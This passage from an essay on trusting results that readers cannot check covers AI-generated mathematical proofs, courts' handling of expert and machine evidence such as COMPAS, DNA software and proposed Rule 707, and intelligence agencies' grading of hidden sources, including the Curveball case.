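Kenny Easwaran argues in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009) that mathematicians want proofs to be transferable, meaning that a suitable expert would become convinced of the conclusion just by considering the steps on the page. The ten numbers from a prime test don't meet this standard. A dishonest or unlucky author could publish ten numbers that fail to reveal that the tested number isn't prime, so the reader has to trust that the author picked them at random. A long proof may be more likely to contain a mistake, but the reader doesn't have to take the author's word for anything.

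The computer scientist Jeffrey Jackson replied the same year that random arguments are transferable. A reader can run the prime test again with her own random numbers, which supports Jackson's view. Easwaran could say that her own test then convinces her, not the published one, but that seems to matter little when the test takes a second. His condition is more important when repeating the test needs the prover's cooperation. A recording of Blum's procedure shouldn't convince anybody else, because the two people in it could have agreed on the coin tosses in advance.

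Fallis seems right about how strongly to believe a result, since a one in a million chance of error is small wherever it comes from. But Easwaran gives a reason a profession might still insist on proofs. If every result depended on some author's honesty, a mathematician who used fifty of them would have to trust fifty people. A formal proof meets Easwaran's standard if the expert may use a computer, since she can run the kernel herself.

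### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Every result in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released two months earlier, came with a Lean proof. In the October release, about 42% of the main results did, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. If each family has one main result, about 156 have a formal proof and 216 do not.

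To check a result with a formal proof, someone needs to run the proof through Lean, look at the axioms and read the statement, but they don't need to know how the model found the proof or how many other problems it failed to solve. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, notes that OpenAI's catalogue lists the review status of its formal proofs as "unchecked". Xie used AI to survey 38 families on prominent problems and recorded a formal proof of the main result for 19 of them, but didn't run any of the proofs. A formal proof can also cover less than the manuscript does. For the Mahler conjectures, which concern the volumes of convex shapes, Xie lists a formal proof only for the symmetric case.

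The other manuscripts need human readers, and problems appeared within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It revised another 14, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) describes. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The 17 manuscripts are about 2.4% of the total, which is a poor estimate of the share that are faulty because hardly anyone could have read the rest carefully by then.

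Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one was formally verified.

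In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Bad writing does little to undermine a theorem that Lean has checked, but it is a serious defect when there is no formal proof, because reading the argument is then the main way to check the theorem.

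Asking another AI model to read a proof is only a partial substitute. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a checking tool called OSVerify, which found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, although the main conclusions still held. In another case, twelve rounds of checks with leading models found nothing wrong with an early draft, and OSVerify then found an error that affected three places. Repeated checks that find no errors are weak evidence if the models tend to miss the same ones.

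Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. If many of those failures were convincing but wrong proofs that OpenAI happened to catch, readers should worry more about the unformalised proofs it did publish. A formal proof also can't show that a result is new. Lean had checked all ten results in the August batch, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

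OpenAI has since asked for more trust than this. On 26 October it said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous open problem. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Outsiders are in the position of Tymoczko's Martians, who accepted results on Simon's word, except that this Simon has withdrawn three papers. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle convince outsiders without revealing the argument, but only if OpenAI has a formal proof. They would also need to see the formal statement to know what the model had proved.

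## How courts treat unexplained expert and machine opinions

Physicists can take their time deciding what to do with OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, but a judge has to rule before a trial ends, often on science she has never studied. In American courts, the judge decides whether jurors may hear an expert's opinion (its admissibility), and the jurors decide how much to believe it (its weight). Courts have changed their minds several times about what the judge should look for.

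### From general acceptance to reliability

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a man on trial for murder wanted the jury to hear from William Marston, a psychologist who had measured his blood pressure during questioning and concluded that he was telling the truth. The trial judge refused, and the appeals court in Washington agreed. It held that the principle behind an expert's opinion must have gained general acceptance in its field, and that Marston's lie detector had not yet done so among physiologists and psychologists.

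A judge can apply this test without understanding any physiology, because she only has to find out what physiologists think. But the result depends on whom she counts as part of the field. If she asks forensic dentists about bitemark comparison, for example, she is asking people who make a living from it. The test can also exclude sound work that is too new for a field to have accepted. New York and several other states still use the test.

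The Supreme Court replaced it in federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two families blamed their sons' birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused birth defects. The families had eight experts, who relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of earlier data. The Court told judges to assess for themselves whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid, and suggested some questions:

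- Can anyone test the theory or technique, and has anyone done so?
- Has it gone through peer review and publication?
- What is its known or potential error rate, and do standards control how people use it?
- Do the relevant scientists generally accept it?

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, feared that judges would have to become amateur scientists. He didn't know what it meant to say that a theory's scientific status depends on its falsifiability, and suspected that some other judges wouldn't either. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues later surveyed 400 state judges for *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001). Only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and about as few understood error rates.

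*Daubert* required judges to focus on an expert's methods, not her conclusions. *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) made that distinction harder to draw. Robert Joiner, an electrician and former smoker with lung cancer, blamed PCBs, toxic chemicals in the fluid of the transformers he worked on. His experts cited research in which infant mice developed a different kind of cancer after massive injections of PCBs. They also cited four studies of workers, but the researchers in one had been unwilling to blame PCBs for the deaths they found, and another concerned workers exposed to mineral oil. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's *ipse dixit*, Latin for "he himself said it".

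Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now combines these requirements. Since December 2023, it has said that whoever offers an expert's opinion must show the judge that, more likely than not:

1. the expert's knowledge will help the jury;
2. the opinion rests on sufficient facts or data;
3. it comes from reliable principles and methods;
4. it reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

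*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains the amendment by saying that the "more likely than not" standard was already the law, but many judges had been leaving these questions to the jury as matters of weight. Jesse Furman is a federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts the rules.

### Can a non-scientist apply these tests rationally?

Scott Brewer, a philosopher and law professor, argued in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998) that judges and jurors without scientific training often can't choose between conflicting experts on good grounds. Suppose two toxicologists disagree about whether a solvent made a worker ill. A judge who can't assess the toxicology herself can look for contradictions, but competent experts on both sides will usually avoid them. The experts' demeanor may mislead her, as Goldman also warns, and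 both may have excellent credentials. To know which credentials matter more, she would need to know the field or consult another expert.

She may still pick the right toxicologist, but Brewer thinks she would have no good reason for the choice. He regards this as unjust to the losing side, because courts owe people decisions that aren't arbitrary. He proposes giving such decisions to people with both legal authority and scientific training.

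Some legal scholars, including Ronald Allen and Edward Imwinkelried, want experts to teach jurors enough to judge the evidence for themselves. A morning of teaching may be enough for jurors to understand why a study needs a control group, but it is unlikely to help them settle a dispute between two toxicologists who both teach well.

A better reply to Brewer is that the side offering an opinion has to show that it is reliable. A judge who can't tell whether it is should exclude it, and she has a good reason to do so without deciding which toxicologist is right. *Joiner* also suggests that some gaps are visible without training, such as the gap between a study of mineral oil and a conclusion about PCBs. Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented in part, made an argument that supports Brewer's side. Joiner's experts had drawn their conclusion from all the studies together, as government scientists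 do when they assess a chemical's risk, and a judge who examines the studies one at a time can miss what they show in combination.

Judges also don't always make the side offering an expert's opinion prove that it is reliable. In January 2002, Louis Pollak, a federal judge in Philadelphia, barred fingerprint examiners from telling a jury that two prints matched, because nobody had properly tested how often examiners were wrong. He then heard more witnesses, including a British examiner who thought the FBI's internal tests were laughably easy. In March he reversed himself, partly because he had seen no evidence that FBI examiners made many mistakes, though nobody had yet looked for such evidence on a large scale.

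Edward Cheng accepts much of the case against *Daubert* but draws a different conclusion from Brewer's. In *The Consensus Rule* (2022), he proposes asking jurors whether the relevant community of experts believes Bendectin causes birth defects, instead of whether it does. Laypeople are better able to answer the first question. However, many lawsuits concern one person's illness or a new product, on which no community of experts has formed a view. Someone also still has to decide which community to ask.

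### A secret risk score

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, in connection with a drive-by shooting. A program called COMPAS rated him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the rating when he refused probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Evidence rules mostly don't apply at sentencing, so the program never had to pass a reliability test like *Daubert*.

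In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of his COMPAS score without knowing how the program had produced it. The company that sold COMPAS treated its formula as a trade secret and wouldn't reveal how the program weighed its inputs. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his argument, noting that he had the company's guide to the program and a list of the questions and answers behind his score, so he could check that the information about him was correct.

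Checking the data in his COMPAS report would have helped Loomis if the program had recorded an arrest that never happened, but it would not have shown him whether the program gave too much weight to real arrests. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The court had refused to let the company that developed COMPAS file a brief.

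The court allowed judges to keep considering the scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required written warnings that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, that nobody had yet validated the program on people in Wisconsin, and that some studies had found possible bias against minorities. These warnings give judges reason to be careful, but they don't include how often people with high scores go on to commit crimes.

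Outsiders can test the accuracy of risk scores without the formula if they have the scores and know whether the people scored reoffended. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS this way in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), using public records from a Florida county. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, compared with about 67% for a simple formula using only a person's age and number of previous convictions. Loomis would have had a stronger argument with figures like these than with a demand for the formula, though a Florida test is only rough evidence about Wisconsin.

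### Asking for the source code

Defendants have asked for more in cases involving probabilistic DNA software. When several people have touched an object, the DNA on it is mixed, and a laboratory may be unable to separate the contributors by traditional methods. The software calculates how much more probable the mixture would be if the defendant had contributed to it than if a stranger had. Companies usually keep the software's source code secret.

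In *State v. Pickett* (2021), New Jersey prosecutors wanted to use a program called TrueAllele to connect Corey Pickett to a gun and a ski mask police had found after a fatal shooting. His lawyers asked for the source code so their experts could prepare for a hearing under *Frye*. The developer pointed to the program's validation studies and offered an inspection under strict conditions, including a million-dollar penalty for mishandling the code. He also said reading all 170,000 lines, at about ten lines an hour, would take eight and a half years.

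The appeals court ordered disclosure under a protective order, so that the defence could examine the code without making it public. It didn't decide whether TrueAllele was reliable. The court reasoned that a program can depart from the published method it is supposed to follow, and that an independent reader of the code may notice this. As an example, the judges cited a DNA program developed by New York City's laboratory. After a federal judge ordered the release of its code in 2016, a defence expert found that the program left out some of the data in certain circumstances, which the laboratory's published descriptions hadn't mentioned.

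Other courts have decided that defendants do not need the code. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld a conviction based partly on TrueAllele. The defence had not seen the source code, but the court found that validation studies and the program's acceptance among scientists were enough to admit the evidence under *Frye*.

Validation studies and code review catch different mistakes. If a fault affects one sample in 500, a validation study of 200 samples has about a 67% chance of including no affected samples, whereas someone reading the code might find the fault in an afternoon. But code without errors can still carry out a bad statistical method. Reading the code also doesn't measure how often the results are wrong, which PCAST found depends heavily on how many people contributed to the DNA mixture and how much DNA each one left.

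### A proposed rule for machines without experts

TrueAllele's developer could at least testify about his program. Rule 702 applies to experts, and it isn't clear that it applies when a party offers a program's output without an expert. For example, a police officer might testify that a face-recognition program matched the defendant to a video, although he only ran the program.

In such a case, the judge may require only the much weaker test of authentication. The law professor Daniel Capra, reporter for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, describes a mail theft prosecution in a 2026 memorandum to the committee. A woman hid an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in an envelope addressed to herself and traced it to the defendant's home. She couldn't explain how the device worked, but she had tried it once on a parcel to her brother. An appeals court held that her testimony was enough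 for authentication.

Proposed Rule 707 would have closed this gap. Under the version published in August 2025, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert witness would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if Rule 702 would have applied to the same opinion from a human witness. The rule exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers and scales. The committee had voted 8–1 to publish it, with the Justice Department against, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

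Of the 59 comments that Capra summarised, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers was among the supporters, arguing that AI output often functions like expert testimony. Many critics thought the rule covered too much. The American Association for Justice (2026), which represents trial lawyers, attacked the exemption for simple instruments, arguing that a mercury thermometer isn't a machine that generates anything and has little in common with a Google Maps search. Others expected parties to spend heavily on experts to defend routine data, or wanted to wait until courts had seen more AI evidence.

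Capra replied that the rule covered only output equivalent to an expert's opinion, so it would not apply to emails and routine records. Even so, Karen's AirTag is an awkward example for him. He thinks the case illustrates the gap, but many people would find it absurd to require an expert before a jury can hear where an AirTag went.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) feared that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence, because it seemed to invite parties to offer AI output without an expert. Capra called this a common misconception, since the rule was meant to make such evidence harder to admit. But the committee put its warning that parties would usually need an expert only in the explanatory note. Lawyers for Civil Justice objected that a note can't control what a rule says.

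The committee accepted much of this in a revised draft, which Furman sets out. The draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated. It requires advance notice to the other side and, except in exceptional circumstances, an expert's explanation of how the system reliably produced the evidence. Under the draft's note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, judges should usually find that its reliability has not been shown. The party offering the evidence may overcome this if an expert describes how the system was trained and if validation studies establish a low error rate. The committee thus prefers explanation but will accept testing, much as Durán and Formanek do.

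On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to put the revised rule forward until it had heard from specialists in technology and law. They met in Boston on 15 October. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), the panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software. On 3 November, Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

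### Treating a chatbot like an absent witness

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin thinks the committee chose the wrong model (article abstract reproduced in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). He notes that no rule of evidence squarely prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If a neighbour had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would normally exclude it, because witnesses generally can't repeat what someone said outside court to prove that it is true. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI systems.

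This would be simple to apply to the officer, and judges wouldn't need to assess the software first. Furman's committee thought hearsay was a poor fit because the usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker in court, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin could answer that hearsay law already has many exceptions for statements by people who never appear, when the circumstances suggest the statements are true. He says this framework suits AI surprisingly well.

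Some hearsay exceptions would fit AI systems poorly, though. Courts admit what a person blurts out in shock partly because she has had no time to invent a lie, and this reasoning doesn't apply to a chatbot. Judges would probably rely more on the general exception for statements with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness. For an AI system, the best guarantee would be evidence that it is usually right about such questions, so the judge would again have to assess validation studies.

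### Ontario's draft rules

Ontario's draft rules for civil cases go further towards requiring disclosure. A court could require a party to identify the AI system it used, the training data, the inputs and the evidence that the system is valid and reliable. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) also describes a rule under which courts would presume that material is inadmissible if it turns out to be AI-generated and nobody had said so.

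The drafters had the most trouble with prompts, the instructions users type into an AI system. Peter Lauwers, the judge who chairs the drafting committee, gives the example of asking a system to compare an employee's productivity, or her *lack* of productivity, with that of her colleagues. The second prompt is likely to produce a more damaging answer. But a lawyer's prompts can reveal legal strategy, which privilege may protect. The draft therefore wouldn't force anyone to disclose prompts, but a judge could refuse to admit the evidence without them.

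The Toronto Lawyers' Association doubted that Ontario needed new rules, since courts could already apply the existing ones to AI. In mid-November, the wording of the draft rules was still confidential while the province's attorney general considered it, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). Lauwers has advised judges to use the draft as a guide in the meantime.

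### What questioning, disclosure and testing can find

Cross-examination works best when a witness has something to reveal. In a 2024 dispute over a trust in New York, which Capra's memorandum recounts, a damages expert had checked his figures with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Under questioning, he couldn't remember what he had asked it, name its sources or explain how it worked. This exposed how little he knew, but not that Copilot's figures were unstable. The court discovered that through a crude test, in which the same prompt gave a different figure each time. Questioning would have been less useful with a radiologist who had an accurate hunch but couldn't explain it either.

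Disclosure can show how an expert reached a conclusion. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes an engineer whom the manufacturer 3M hired after a fatal explosion in Houston. Opposing lawyers found a trace of ChatGPT in a 14,000-page production of documents. While they were questioning him before the trial, he handed over about 350 pages of his chats without a court order. In one, he had asked ChatGPT to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". Like the consultant who settled on the merger before looking for arguments, he seems to have started with the answer, so jurors had reason to give his report much less weight. They found 3M 30% at fault, though possibly for reasons other than the chats.

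Lawyers are still arguing about how far this kind of disclosure should go. In a Connecticut lawsuit against Shell, a magistrate judge ordered the plaintiffs to produce their expert's AI prompts because they were part of her method. The order is on hold while another judge reviews it. Unlike prompts, source code and training data would make sense to few lawyers without the help of a hired expert, and a poor defendant may be unable to afford one.

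Validation is the only one of the three that measures how often a source is right, and it works even when nobody can explain the source's reasoning. In an article that Capra excerpts, Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney borrow a question from two computer scientists, who ask whether you would rather fly in an untested aircraft with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or in an unexplained one that has completed 100 flights safely. Most people would choose the second. But by the arithmetic for clean records, 100 safe flights can't rule out a crash rate of nearly 3%, so that record alone wouldn't be enough for people to board an airliner.

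Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito take the stricter view that courts should exclude the output of neural networks, because *Daubert* requires judges to assess the method and not just the results. This seems too strict, since error rates are among the *Daubert* factors. They are right to worry about programs that score well for the wrong reason, like the one that recognised wolves by the snow in the photographs. The revised note to Rule 707 deals with this partly by telling judges to ask whether the testing conditions resembled the case at hand, and whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system.

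### How much to believe what the judge lets in

Jurors can learn very little about how strong evidence is from a ruling that it is admissible. Rule 702 requires a judge to find it more likely than not that a method is reliable, so she should admit an opinion whether she is 60% or 95% sure of this. Suppose for simplicity that a reliable method is always right, that an unreliable one gives a "yes" half the time regardless of the truth, and that a juror starts out 50% sure that the true answer is "yes". After the method gives a "yes", the juror should be 80% sure if the method is 60% likely to be reliable, and 97.5% sure if it is 95% likely to be. In a criminal trial, a juror might acquit at 80% and convict at 97.5%.

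How much to believe an opinion also depends on evidence unrelated to the method that produced it. A face-recognition program might recognise the right person 90% of the time and wrongly match one stranger in 1,000. If police use it on one suspect who is already 50% likely to be guilty based on other evidence, a match raises that to about 99.9%. If they instead search 50,000 driving-licence photographs, with a 50% chance that the culprit is among them, they should expect about 50 false matches. Each person matched then has less than a 1% chance of being the culprit, even though a judge could find the program equally reliable in both cases.

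An opinion that a court excludes can still have value as evidence. If Marston's lie detector was right 70% of the time, its result should have more than doubled the odds that Frye was telling the truth. The court kept the result from the jury because other scientists hadn't accepted the test, but an outsider reading about the trial would have had no reason to ignore it completely.

Jurors get little help in judging machine outputs. The revised note to Rule 707 suggests telling them that machines make mistakes and that they shouldn't assume an output is reliable just because a machine produced it. An earlier version also suggested telling them not to assume it was unreliable. Under either version, jurors would learn how often the machine is wrong only if a lawyer presented the figures.

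## How intelligence agencies grade hidden sources

Unlike jurors, who can at least see the expert testifying, a minister who reads in an intelligence report that a foreign army is about to attack may not learn who said so or how that person could know. The agency withholds this because a detail such as who attended a meeting could lead the foreign government to the informant. The minister can't question the informant or compile his track record, but the agency's officers may be able to do both, and they give her their assessment as a grade or a short description of the source.

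### The Admiralty code

The best-known grading system is the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed around the Second World War and NATO still uses. An officer gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information.

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
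| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

Suppose a clerk in a naval port reports that a submarine will sail on Thursday. Officers could check 15 of his 20 earlier reports about ships' movements, and 13 of those were right. He gets a B, the grade the US Army's field manual gives to sources with a history of mostly valid information. The officer grading his report then tries to ignore who sent it and judges how likely it is from everything else she knows. A satellite photograph shows lorries delivering food to the submarine, but nothing else points to Thursday. She decides that the report is probably true and marks it B2. If a second informant who didn't hear it from the clerk also says Thursday, she can raise the 2 to a 1.

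The clerk earned his B by reporting on ships' movements. If he next reports the range of the submarine's missiles, the officer has no record of how reliable the clerk is on that subject. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, suggested rating a source separately on each kind of information it provides.

### What the grades mean to the people who use them

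Samet asked 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course how likely a report was to be true if they knew only one of its grades. Their answers ranged from 40% to 80% for a "fairly reliable" source, and also for "possibly true" information. Two captains reading the same grade could therefore disagree about whether a report was more likely to be true than false.

The captains agreed much more closely on which grades were higher. When Samet compared their rankings of the 25 combinations from A1 to E5, the average correlation between two captains was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. The code therefore seems fairly good for ranking reports but bad for conveying how much to believe any one of them. Ordinary users may be less consistent than these captains, because Samet had excluded another 12 officers whose answers were incoherent.

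The Army told officers to judge the source and the information independently, but they rarely seem to have done so. Samet describes a field exercise from the 1960s in which 87% of the ratings were matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. B2 alone made up 74%, and a reader learns very little from a grade that most reports receive. Of the captains in Samet's own study, 24 said they couldn't truly make the two judgements independently.

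Samet thought the captains had a point. If an officer knows nothing about a report except who sent it, the source's reliability is her best guide to whether the report is true. But if she bases her accuracy rating on it, her readers may count it twice. Suppose she starts out undecided, becomes 80% sure because the clerk is usually right, and writes B2. A reader who takes the 2 to mean 80%, and then gives the clerk's word the same weight again because of the B, will end up 94% sure.

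### A good source with an implausible report

A reader has more trouble when the letter and number conflict. On average, Samet's captains gave an A5 report, an improbable claim from a completely reliable source, a 38% chance of being true. They gave an E1 report, a confirmed claim from an unreliable source, about a 75% chance. Preferring the E1 report is reasonable, since confirmation by other people is evidence for a claim regardless of who made it first.

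The A5 is harder to interpret because the reader can't tell from the grade whether the officer had already allowed for the source's reliability when she chose the 5. The Army defined the number as the probability that the report is true in light of all *other* information, so a 5 should describe how probable the claim was before the reliable source made it. Suppose that probability was 5%, and that the source reports such events 90% of the time when they are real and 5% of the time when they aren't. The reader should then be about 49% sure that the report is true. But if the officer had already allowed for the source, the reader should stay at 5%.

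Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) asked 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public to rate information with such mismatched grades. The analysts rated E1 information as slightly more likely to be accurate than A5 information, but rated A5 as more trustworthy. An agency may therefore get different answers if it asks analysts which of two reports they trust or which is more likely to be true. The public also rated A5 as more trustworthy, but showed no clear difference on accuracy.

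An earlier study found that analysts who rated the same combination of grades twice were less consistent when the two grades clashed. Kelly and colleagues suspected that the scoring formula had produced this result, because it scored answers near the ends of the scale as more consistent, and matching grades such as A1 and E5 tend to get those answers. The pattern disappeared with a different formula, and they call the evidence inconclusive. Their participants saw only the grades, without any actual report, so the experiments can't show how analysts treat an A5 claim on a subject they know well.

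### Curveball

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies told the government with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, part of a 2005 report to President George W. Bush, traces this judgment largely to one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. He claimed Iraq had built mobile factories for biological agents. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), which searched for the weapons after the invasion, he described seven of them, said three had begun production, and named engineers who worked on them. The group found no evidence that the programme had existed.

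A foreign intelligence service questioned Curveball and refused the Americans direct access to him, saying that he disliked Americans and would not talk to them. It gave its notes to the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the Pentagon that handled human sources, which sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001 without trying to establish whether he was telling the truth. Only one American official met him before the war, and that official had doubts afterward.

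Over the next two years the agencies became much more certain, though the evidence for the mobile factories still came almost entirely from Curveball.

| Date | What the agencies told their readers |
|---|---|
| December 2000 | "Credible reporting from a single source suggests" that Iraq has produced biological agents, but they cannot confirm it. |
| October 2001 | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents. |
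| September 2002 | "We know" that Iraq has developed mobile production. |
| October 2002 | Iraq "has" biological weapons. |

Copied reports add no evidence, but they can easily seem to. The commission noticed this in the President's Daily Brief, a set of short articles the president receives each morning. A "daily drumbeat" of articles on one topic seemed to confirm a claim even when all the articles came from the same source.

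Analysts also believed that three other people had each backed up Curveball in a single report. One of them took back his story in October 2003. Another had come to the agencies through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. A foreign service and the CIA's operations branch had both judged him a fabricator, and Defense HUMINT issued a notice saying so in May 2002 but never recalled his report. By July, analysts were using it again.

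The Admiralty code would have helped somewhat here. Curveball had no record that anyone had checked, so he should have received an F, however many reports he sent. But his claims might well have received a 1 because three apparently separate sources supported them. The grade F1 doesn't show which sources the 1 depends on, so a reader who later heard that one of them was a fabricator would not have known to lower it.

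Colin Powell, the secretary of state, used both Curveball's claims and the fabricator's in his speech to the United Nations on 5 February 2003. He had been trying to remove doubtful material from the speech, but nobody told him that the agencies had discredited the fabricator nearly a year earlier, or that people in the CIA's operations branch had serious doubts about Curveball. The CIA formally withdrew Curveball's reports in May 2004.

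The commission called the agencies' work on Iraq's weapons a major intelligence failure. It blamed the Pentagon for failing to vet Curveball, CIA analysts for relying on him because he told them what they already believed, and the agencies' leaders for not passing on doubts about him. It found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions.

The commission did not blame analysts for suspecting Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had produced about 30,000 litres of biological agents, far more than the agencies had thought, and had hidden much of the programme. But analysts came to treat this reasonable suspicion as settled, and some took evidence against it as a sign that Iraq was still hiding things. Hindsight can easily make a commission unfair, but there is little reason to worry about that in Powell's case, because people inside the agencies already had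 the doubts he needed to hear.

### What American analysts must now tell their readers

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the American intelligence agencies. Its Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including whether a source had access to the information, what his motives might be and whether anyone has validated him. Analysts must also separate what sources reported from their own assumptions, consider other explanations, and say whether a judgement has changed since their last report. ODNI first issued the standards in 2007 and approved them again in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*. The amended directive also requires annual training in them.

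The directive gives fixed meanings to words for probability:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

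With such a table, Samet's captains could not have given "fairly reliable" meanings that ranged from 40% to 80%. But the table's ranges are still wide, and it has no term for a risk below 1%, which could matter a great deal if the risk is a nuclear attack.

Analysts may also state how confident they are in the basis for a judgement. Suppose two analysts each report that a coup is likely. One relies on intercepted messages and three independent informants, the other on a single unvetted defector. A reader who has to act tonight might treat the two reports alike, but a reader who can wait a week has more reason to wait with the second, because new information could easily change its conclusion.

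The directive bans putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two. Official advice says analysts should assign them independently. Kelly and colleagues object, arguing that nobody can coherently call an event 99% likely and have low confidence in that figure, because 99% leaves so little room for error.

Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, lists four ways to present sources: numbered citations, citations in an appendix, descriptions of individual sources, and a summary of the sources as a whole. According to pangearesearch's *Show Your Work*, analysts must cite a source when they quote it and when a particular judgement depends on it. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* now lists a supplement on publicly and commercially available information. An official quoted in GovCIO Media &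 Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* called it the first of several updates the agencies would need.

### What a description can replace

Under these rules, a report on the mobile factories might have included a summary like this one, invented for illustration:

*Our judgement depends almost entirely on one Iraqi asylum seeker who says he worked on the programme. A foreign service questioned him and has not let us do so. Nobody has confirmed his account, and he may hope that it will help him gain asylum.*

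A reader of this summary still couldn't inspect the reasoning but would have most of what she needs to apply the probability models. She would know roughly how many independent sources there were, why the main one might lie, and that nobody could say how often he was right. She could reasonably conclude that the claim deserved further investigation but was far from certain.

The reader would also be relying on whoever wrote the summary. If the writer hadn't heard about the doubts in the CIA's operations branch, the summary would omit them, and the reader couldn't tell. A description would not have been enough unless later reports repeated it. The December 2000 report mentioned a single source and a lack of confirmation, much as the directives now require, but later reports dropped the warning. The rule about explaining changes might have helped more, because an analyst would have had little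 new evidence to justify moving from "cannot confirm" to "we know."

Samet wanted to replace the Admiralty code's two grades with one probability that a report is true. The minister would then see more clearly how much to believe the report. But a probability alone would be harder to correct, because when a source turns out to be a fabricator, someone has to know which probabilities depended on him. Including a description of the sources with the probability would avoid this problem.

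### Do the standards make analysts more accurate?

Directive 203's requirements are much better documented than its effect on judgements. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* identifies three assumptions behind the directive: that people can apply its standards consistently, that the standards capture the main elements of good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgements. Its two experiments on the first assumption found practical limits on how reliably people can use the standards to assess reports. If two reviewers often disagree about whether a report meets a standard, a favourable review is weak evidence that the report is well reasoned.

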